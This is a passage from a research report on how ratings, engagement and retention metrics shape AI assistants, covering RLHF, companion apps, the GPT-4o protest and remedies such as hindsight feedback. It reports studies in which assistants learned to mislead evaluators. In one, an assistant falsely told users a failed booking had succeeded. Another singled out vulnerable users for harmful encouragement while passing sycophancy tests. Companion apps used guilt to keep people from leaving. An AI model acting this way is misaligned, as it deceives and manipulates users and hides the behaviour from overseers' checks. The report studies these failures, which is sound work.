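|---|---|---|
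| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model invented more persuasive evidence about the stories. The programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. But this model had learned from two automatic tests rather than from ratings. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to imitate evaluators' quick checks, so the programming result comes from training on a substitute for human judgement.

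The story experiment has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the model was given only the beginning of each story. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that was too little to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

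Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena choices with a newer model, full stories and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. But the new result removes the best evidence that ordinary preference training on this task makes answers more persuasive but not more accurate.

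The danger shown by the original experiment is still real, because people often rate answers they cannot check. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another setting. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common.

### Training on users' own reactions

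Most of these studies used choices by paid workers or website visitors. A company can instead train directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this, using language models to play the users and give the feedback.

In one simulation, the assistant tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it for themselves, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip.

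In another simulation, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only users whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent rewarded the assistant for encouraging them. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the assistant learned to encourage them and to give everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change.

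Williams and colleagues designed situations in which harmful answers received the best feedback, and they concede that some of the set-ups were unrealistic. Their experiments show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such feedback where it exists, but not how often real users give it.

Meta later trained a model on real users' reactions but did not look for the same kind of targeting. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

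Training with a weight of 0.1 on predicted Love reactions raised the real rate of these reactions by 9.7% in an A/B test, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When training optimized too strongly for Love reactions, the model learned to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

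People often use the heart to close a friendly conversation, so the model had learned an easy way to get hearts. This is much milder than the behaviour in the simulations. But Han and colleagues report averages, which could look harmless even if the model treated a vulnerable 2% of users very differently.

### Models trained to be warm

Companies also make assistants warmer on purpose, and the UK trial found that people like warm assistants more. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making models warmer also makes them less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its content. They then trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites.

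The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was an average of 7.43 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so the increase was often large in proportion. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

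The difference depended on what else the user said:

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Someone who is sad and mistaken may be especially likely to welcome a warm reply, so their rating could hide the error.

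A control experiment makes it unlikely that retraining itself caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so they had not simply become less capable. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

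The experiment shows that something people rate highly can conflict with accuracy, as in the lower rows of the table for the best of 16 replies. It doesn't show that training on ratings makes models inaccurate, because the models learned from rewritten examples instead. The conflict may depend on how developers make a model warm. Instructing three of the models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training them did, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that examples of kind but honest disagreement could teach both warmth and accuracy.

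### What else ratings teach

People give low ratings to answers that are wrong, confusing or irrelevant, as well as to those that are unwelcome. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". A company that ignored such ratings would lose a cheap source of information about failures. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a reward model based on ordinary people's choices helped an assistant answer many more questions correctly. Meta's researchers found that replies likely to earn a heart tended to score well for helpfulness but worse for safety.

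Developers also rarely rely on ratings alone. The preference model for Claude 2 combined people's judgements of helpfulness with an AI's judgements of harmlessness. OpenAI adds written principles and checks of correctness. Training for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finishes with tasks that a program can mark, where a wrong answer earns no credit however charming it is.

These additions can fail too. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during the final stage of training, which used tasks with checkable answers. Grading a model's maths answers teaches it little about when to disagree over politics, but the researchers do not explain why this training made the model more agreeable.

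Written principles can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI judge to score answers for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A small model trained on this judge's scores agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge gave those values less weight. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. A company therefore has to check that its principles include honest disagreement as well as kindness.

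A more direct remedy is to subtract points from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the assistant as little as possible. They have not tested it, and it requires reliably detecting both the false claim and the agreement. Without a correction like this, a training signal may leave a problem unchanged. For example, Anthropic's preference model neither favoured nor penalised disempowering answers.

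### Whether released models have become less sycophantic

OpenAI's new launch checks and the research on remedies give some reason to expect improvement, but the published results can't establish a trend because the studies used different tests and models. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked assistants "Are you sure?" and found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Yang and colleagues tested much smaller models with a series of increasingly forceful objections, and their final models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 43% to 68% of cases.

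A model's sycophancy can also change after release. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An assistant that remembers its users could become more agreeable as it learns about them, even if its developer has made the underlying model less sycophantic.

To measure a trend, researchers would need to give the same test to successive versions of the same assistant, with and without information about the user. Some users should be right, so that a model that had learned to contradict everyone would not appear to have improved.

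## Time spent and return visits as measures of value

Few users rate responses with a thumbs button, but a company can record how all of them use its product. The woman in Leeds gave her assistant an engagingness rating of 75 because she found it interesting to talk to, but companies usually use "engagement" to mean how many messages a customer sends, how many minutes she stays, whether she comes back and whether she keeps paying. Companies can collect these figures without a survey, and users are unlikely to inflate them out of politeness. But people use a product more for several reasons, and only some of those reasons mean that the user is benefiting.

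| Figure that rises | Because the assistant is useful | Because it is pleasant | Because it is slow to finish the job | Because the user is attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | She brings it more problems | She enjoys the chat | It needs ten replies to fix one formula | She feels she must tell it about her day |
| Minutes | They work through a long contract | She lingers over its jokes | She keeps correcting its mistakes | She finds it hard to say goodbye |
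| Return visits | Yesterday's advice worked | She looks forward to it | Yesterday's answer failed | She feels uneasy after a day without it |
| Subscriptions | It saves her more than it costs | She pays for it as she would for a game | She hits the free limit before the job is done | Cancelling would feel like leaving a friend |

Message counts and time spent are the hardest measures to interpret, because a better assistant can lower them. Suppose a man brings an assistant ten spreadsheet problems a month and needs ten messages to solve each. A new version needs only four, so he starts bringing it twenty problems. He now sends 80 messages a month instead of 100, but solves twice as many problems. His return visits probably rise, which makes them a better guide in this case, but they would also rise if he had just grown fond of the assistant.

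### Chai's experiments on retention

The app Chai lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In an early paper on training chatbots for usage, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, reasoned that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They tracked three figures:

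- Conversation length: the average number of messages a user sends in a session.
- Retry rate: the share of replies that users ask the chatbot to write again.
- Day-30 retention: the share of new users who use the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

The researchers trained small reward models on users' behaviour instead of their stated preferences. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a reply, another whether the user would accept the reply without a retry, and a third whether both would happen. Chai then used these models for best-of-N sampling, usually with four candidate replies to each message.

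In an A/B test, Chai gave separate groups of new users one of the three reward models or none, and followed them for 30 days. The table compares each reward model with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
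| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. The gap between the first two rows is probably not due to chance, since the margins of error on retention were about 4.5 points. According to the abstract, lengthening conversations by up to 70% translates into a rise in retention of more than 30%. But the model with that rise in retention lengthened conversations by only 17%. A company that used conversation length as a quick substitute for retention would have ranked these models wrongly.

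Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be due to chance. One trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. Because so many ratings were four stars, the low ratings provided most of the information.

These percentages are relative, so a 30% rise in retention could mean that 13 users in 100 remained after a month instead of 10. The chatbot was also far weaker than current ones. A more lasting problem is that Irvine and colleagues did not ask whether the users who stayed were better off. Some of the extra use of this entertainment app was surely extra enjoyment, but the same figures would have risen if people had found it harder to stop. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later Chai paper, concedes that retention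 may not match "the metrics that are of true interest". It proposes average time spent per visiting user instead, which has the same weakness.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, any extra time they then spend in the app conflicts with what they just said they want. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In each of 200 trials per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and classified the app's reply.

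In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pleading or a hint of something the user would miss. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to improve well-being, produced no such replies, and including the 200 goodbyes sent to it lowers the overall figure to 31%. The researchers supplied the 1,200 goodbyes themselves, although the abstract describes them as "real farewells".

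Across three datasets covering other chatbots and Flourish, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of real conversations. If users of the five apps say goodbye at similar rates, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would end with a manipulative reply. Heavy users would see more of them, because goodbyes were more common in long conversations. The companies may not have planned these replies, since a language model playing a lonely or jealous character could produce them without instructions to do so.

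To measure how a chatbot's reply to a goodbye affects usage, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and said how likely they would be to stop using it.

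| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

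The paper's most quoted result, that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×", refers to the number of messages people sent. They sent another 3.60 messages on average after the hint, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. Time spent rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds.

The extra use did not come from extra enjoyment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but had no detectable effect on how enjoyable people expected continuing to be. About three-quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, and many apparently replied out of politeness, but a dashboard would still have counted their messages as engagement.

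Participants' intentions to quit rose in response to the pleading and the grabbed arm, but not the hint, which kept people longest. A company tracking both time spent and intentions to quit could therefore adopt the hint without seeing any sign of trouble. However, these participants read only one exchange. Someone who met the same trick every evening might learn to ignore it, or might leave the app.

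### How return visits influenced ChatGPT

Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used the chatbot, which some colleagues found controversial. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

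Return visits were one of the measures used to choose the over-flattering April 2025 update. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the chosen version's answers and were also more likely to return daily. Flattery could have raised both results. If so, the higher return rate added little to the preference result as evidence of a better assistant.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers first picked the versions of ChatGPT with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then chose among them partly by usage. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further than this evidence, summarising the investigation as showing that OpenAI optimised the chatbot "specifically to boost interaction rates". Even as a secondary criterion, usage can affect how a product develops, because each release becomes the starting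 point for the next.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

If heavy use of an assistant harms people, an increase in time spent with it is a bad sign. The best-known evidence comes from a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 981 people completed the study. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 had signed up, so most dropped out or failed to meet the requirements.

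The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of the assistant (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice). This made nine groups of about 109 people.

People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The gap between text and voice may partly reflect how long it takes to say something aloud, so the two voices are a fairer comparison. The engaging voice added 0.6 minutes a day, or about 11%, over the neutral one.

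Participants' average use of the chatbot ranged from about one minute a day to nearly 28, and those who used it longer ended the month lonelier, with less social contact, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use. Fang and colleagues write in a heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness and socialising, but the trial can't show that because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum.

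Heavy use could have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier could have turned to the chatbot. Phang and colleagues found that people with less social contact at the start later used it slightly more (r = −0.09). Fang and colleagues adjusted for such starting differences, but the adjustment can't remove the effect of a break-up or a lost job in the second week. Usage was also only modestly correlated with the change in social contact (r = −0.217), accounting for about 5% of the variation.

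A daily limit would help heavy users if long sessions cause loneliness, but if lonely people are seeking company, it could take away some of the little they have. To find out which is true, researchers would have to assign the limit at random and compare loneliness between those with and without it at the end.

Usage also complicates comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Fang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same time with ChatGPT. But six minutes a day was about average for people assigned the engaging voice and well above average for those assigned text. Matching people on time therefore compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, who might have been more dependent anyway. Researchers usually keep the benefit of random assignment by comparing whole groups, however much each person used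 ChatGPT.

The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and social contact both fell slightly across all participants over the month, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### A well-being app that encourages regular use

The Flourish app didn't try to stop users from leaving in the goodbye study, but it has features meant to bring them back. It awards badges, tracks streaks and sends reminders to those who opt in. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users feel, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity such as journaling or complimenting someone. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using the app benefits people.

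In autumn 2024, researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. They asked the app group to use it at least two days a week. The students reported their own well-being in up to four surveys.

| Outcome | Result for the app group, compared with the waiting list |
|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Better (p = 0.020) |
| Loneliness | Fell more (p = 0.038) |
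| Sense of belonging | Better (p = 0.030) |
| Resilience | Better (p = 0.047) |
| Mindfulness | Held steady while the waiting list's fell (p = 0.045) |
| Flourishing, a broad measure of a good life | Held steady while the waiting list's fell (p = 0.032) |
| Closeness to the university | No significant difference (p = 0.070) |
| Negative emotions | No detectable difference |
| Depression, anxiety and stress | No detectable difference |

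The gains were small. The largest difference the researchers highlight, in positive emotions at week six, was a third of a standard deviation. All six significant results have p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing the first eight outcomes in the table. They all point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring. But the students knew whether they had the app, and those on the waiting list were given no alternative activity, so expectations or a little extra attention could have produced gains of this size.

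Cachia and colleagues report that students used the app an average of 3.49 days a week, and take this as a sign of its appeal. That figure is hard to reconcile with their averages for the three fortnights, 5.85, 4.58 and 5.46 days, which come to about 2.6 days a week. Only 43% of students reached the suggested two days a week throughout. Students reported these numbers themselves by copying them from a log in the app.

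The authors have a stake in the result. Cachia and Zhao are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish. De Freitas, the senior author, advises the company and owns shares in it. He also led the goodbye study in which Flourish compared so well with its rivals. The students' data and the analysis code are public, so others can check the results.

The trial is modest evidence that a product can encourage regular use and still benefit people. It doesn't show that the streaks and badges helped, because every app user had them. A third group using the same app without these features would show whether they increase the benefit or only the number of visits. The app also took little time, roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week by the researchers' estimate, whereas people in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged about 37. Counting daily visits would not distinguish an app that prompts people to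 go and see a friend from a chatbot that keeps them talking until midnight.

### What companies say they aim for

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about "time spent or clicks" than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions. But the company still tracks whether people return each day, week or month, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

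Return visits are a better measure than minutes for an assistant that finishes jobs quickly, as in the spreadsheet example. But they show usefulness only if people aren't returning for flattery or out of attachment, and OpenAI's April update had raised return visits. In the same statement, OpenAI says it is working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer at the time.

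The company later made a similar promise when it introduced advertising: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, gives a cynical reading in which the company will instead optimise for retention, then for paying customers and then for revenue from each one. The promise does not rule that out. Advertising also gives the company a reason to encourage frequent visits, because a free user who visits daily can see more adverts than one who visits twice a month, whereas subscribers pay the same however often they visit. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would extend its advertising trial to five more countries, including the UK and Japan.

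A former OpenAI researcher makes the same argument in DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, warning that the company may already be eroding its principles to raise engagement. The essay relies on earlier reports for its claim that OpenAI optimises for daily users, so it is not separate evidence of this.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its assistant should behave, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not from compulsion. Claude should not encourage reliance that a person would reject on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who wants to improve their skills would not be.

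This standard separates two of the reasons for returning that a visit count combines. It is harder to apply than a visit count because someone has to find out what users would endorse. It also governs how Claude should behave, not which figures managers use to choose between versions. Anthropic writes that commercial success funds its research and gives it influence, so the company has its own reasons to want people to come back.

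### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the new model validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Some users said that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and by October customers could choose a friendlier personality.

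The users who protested may have lost something valuable. They had used GPT-4o for months, so they knew far more about its effects than someone who rates a single reply. Some had probably learned how to get good work from it, and for those who wanted company, its warmth was part of the benefit. Another model could be better on average and still worse for them. If so, their protest resembles later endorsement, which is stronger evidence of value than a thumbs-up.

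The protest may instead have shown how attached people had become. In the month-long UK trial, average liking for warm assistants fell while sadness at parting from them grew, so people can miss an assistant without having gained much from it. In Phang and colleagues' late 2024 survey, heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode were slightly more distressed than other users by changes to its voice or personality. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is enough people for a loud protest even if nearly everyone else was content.

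Some people who missed GPT-4o may also have been safer without it. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. But that finding concerns people in distress and has little bearing on a novelist who preferred GPT-4o's prose.

Both readings could be right, even about the same person. The complaints don't show how common each was, because they came from people who chose to speak up and who described their feelings rather than what they could no longer do. OpenAI could have learned more by keeping a random group of willing users on GPT-4o and comparing their work, mood and social contact with those of people who had switched. Attachment would be the better explanation if the switchers' distress faded within weeks and nothing else got worse. If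 they finished less work or felt worse months later, that would mean they had lost something useful.

A drop in usage doesn't show whether a product has become less useful, since people may leave because it has stopped helping them or because it has stopped flattering them. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

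## Ways of asking that come closer to actual benefit

People who rate an assistant right after a conversation are often predicting how its help will turn out, and much of their evidence comes from the assistant. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls developers' heavy reliance on such ratings "alignment myopia" and argues that they should train assistants for people's long-term well-being instead. Developers would need better evidence of what helps to do that. Some proposals change when or how people give feedback, while others keep the rating and add a second source of evidence.

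### Waiting for the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on judgements made after the purchase. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. During training, a language model played the customers and simulated what happened to them:

1. A customer needs a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and has three products to choose from. The chatbot has a table of features and prices, but the customer has to ask.
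2. The chatbot answers, and the customer buys one of the products or none.
3. The simulation reveals whether the product has the feature.
4. Knowing this, the customer compares the conversation with another one and picks the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices.

Training on immediate feedback skips the third step, so a chatbot can get a higher rating by raising the customer's hopes. Exaggerating doesn't raise a rating given in hindsight, because the chatbot's claims don't affect what the simulation reveals. This holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as the model running it doesn't see the conversation.

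Liang and colleagues also scored how well each customer did. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays £1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs £800 scores 0.8. In the simulations, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while this score fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did.

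Two hundred real people then used the chatbots, half with each kind. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and then those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
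| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at people's first answers would have seen no difference between a chatbot that misled them and one that served them well. When people answered the same question minutes later, the difference was clear.

Real people took part, but their purchases were hypothetical. The researchers assigned each requirement, the trained chatbots had produced their replies in advance, and nobody had to keep a television that didn't suit them. The score was also based mainly on the same result that people learned before giving their second rating, so that rating was likely to match the score.

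Real consequences usually take longer to appear. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes following up days or weeks later with users who opt in, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, though these users may differ from those who don't opt in. Simulation avoids the wait, but it works best when the outcome is easy to predict. For example, a table can show whether a television has an 8K screen, but a simulation of how the manager in Leeds would react is only a guess.

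Asking later also fails when users never discover the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users often regretted actions that didn't fit their values but mostly kept their false beliefs. Signs of such beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of such actions in 0.018%, so asking later would mainly catch the rarer harm. The researchers add that people who regret following advice may never return to report it, which is a reason to contact users rather than wait for them to return.

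### Asking what happened

An assistant's charm is less likely to affect answers to "Did the code run?" than answers to "How helpful was the assistant?" Sometimes a company can find out whether the assistant helped without asking the user. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support assistant, where a problem counts as solved if the customer is not passed to a human and does not get in touch again within seven days. This measure covers every customer, including those who never press a thumbs button, but it also counts a problem as solved when the customer gave up.

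"Did you act on the advice?" is also a factual question, but it measures influence more than benefit. In the UK advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues found that more than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. People were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the assistant flattered them more. The flattery finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers did not randomize flattery. If it is right, a company that trained its assistant to get more people to act on its advice could still end up rewarding flattery.

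Finding out whether the advice helped requires a comparison group, such as the people in the same trial who talked about their hobbies. Participants rated how much the advice made them feel better on a five-point scale, and those who followed it gave ratings about one point higher than those who did not, whichever topic they had discussed. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants developed worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. Without the hobby group, the higher ratings would have looked like a benefit of personal advice, and the worse symptoms like a harm.

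Asking "Would you do the same again?" invites people to weigh the consequences for themselves. It suits decisions with no correct answer, but a lucky or unlucky outcome can sway the reply.

### Checking ratings against outcomes

A company can't follow up every conversation, but it can measure outcomes for a sample of users and estimate how well ratings predict them. The estimate has to match the decision the company wants to make. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proves that an automated score can predict outcomes among the users within each experiment without predicting which product changes improve outcomes, and vice versa. The same argument applies to user ratings. A company that wants to use ratings to choose design changes therefore needs a record of many past changes, with each one's effect on ratings and on outcomes.

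Chance errors make the link in such a record look weaker than it is:

Observed R² = κ_S · κ_Y · true R²

R² is the share of the variation in one set of effects that the other set predicts. κ_S is the share of the variation in measured effects on the score that reflects real differences between changes, and κ_Y is the same share for the outcome. In Schultzberg's illustration, the true R² is 0.6 and the two shares are 0.8 and 0.5, so the company observes an R² of only 0.24. It can correct this estimate by subtracting the known sampling error of each experiment.

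Sometimes the link really is weak. Schultzberg tested the method on 183 past experiments by the website Upworthy. Both effects were measured precisely, but one barely predicted the other, and under the resulting decision rule, every change needed a full experiment.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, had more success at Netflix. They compared conclusions from 14 days of data with the effects measured on day 63 in 200 A/B tests, and about 95% of the conclusions agreed. But the early data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were worth launching according to the later data. The researchers were also predicting a measure from earlier readings of the same measure, which is easier than predicting a user's benefit from a rating.

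*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most thought that an effect rarely changes direction over time, but they named exceptions, including changes to the quality of content. For example, Facebook stopped using certain quality signals, such as its clickbait detector, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell at first, then rose above that of the comparison group within three months.

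Praise and easy agreement may work more like clickbait than a faster menu, so early ratings could be least reliable for the most worrying changes described in this report. Over the long term, however, the platforms mostly measured usage, and higher usage after two years doesn't show that people were better off.

The check can also go out of date. Once a company starts launching changes based on ratings alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect outcomes. Schultzberg proposes continuing to run full experiments on a random share of them. This takes time and delays some good changes, but without it the company could not tell if its ratings had stopped predicting outcomes.

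### Adjusting for style

Statistical adjustment is much cheaper because it needs no new data. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, published a method for separating how an answer looks from what it contains. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: length and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the formula is

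Log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ · (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

Each β is a model's strength, each L is the length of its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and γ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it relative to the size of the answers. Twenty extra tokens hardly matter in a 500-token answer but double the length of a 20-token one.

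Suppose A writes 600 tokens and B writes 400, A's strength is 0.1 higher than B's, and γ is 1. The length term is 200 / 1,000, or 0.2, so the log-odds are 0.3 and A wins 57% of the votes. If the answers were equally long, A would win 52%, so most of its lead came from length.

When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted Chatbot Arena's rankings for the length and formatting of responses, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had a far larger effect than formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has published its ranking code for others to use.

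The adjusted score still measures preference. Warmth, agreement and unfounded confidence were not among the four features, so their effects remain in β. Prolific's adjusted HUMAINE ranking covers more of them, but no list can include everything that makes an answer pleasing. Even a complete list would not correct for votes from people who believed a well-written mistake.

Adjustment can also remove some of the usefulness. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and often better, and the regression can't show whether people voted for it because it was longer or because it was better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and say they want to run randomised trials. To isolate length, researchers would have to show people longer and shorter versions of an answer with the same content.

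The effect of style also varies between groups of voters and over time. Length was the style factor that most influenced votes in Chatbot Arena in 2024, but longer answers did slightly worse in HUMAINE by 2026. An adjustment for style estimated from one group's votes could mislead when applied to another's.

### Adding expert judges

Experts can notice problems that users miss. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made the answers more soothing. As a friend, it agreed more with the writer's view of events and offered fewer other ways of seeing them, while as a therapist it did the reverse.

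Ninety-four American adults then each read a post and its three answers. On average, they rated the friend's answers 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference so small that the researchers treated the two as equivalent. Participants also looked for specific behaviours in the answers. Two clinically trained raters had both identified 30 instances of the assistant endorsing the writer's view, and the participants, by majority vote, found only 18 of them.

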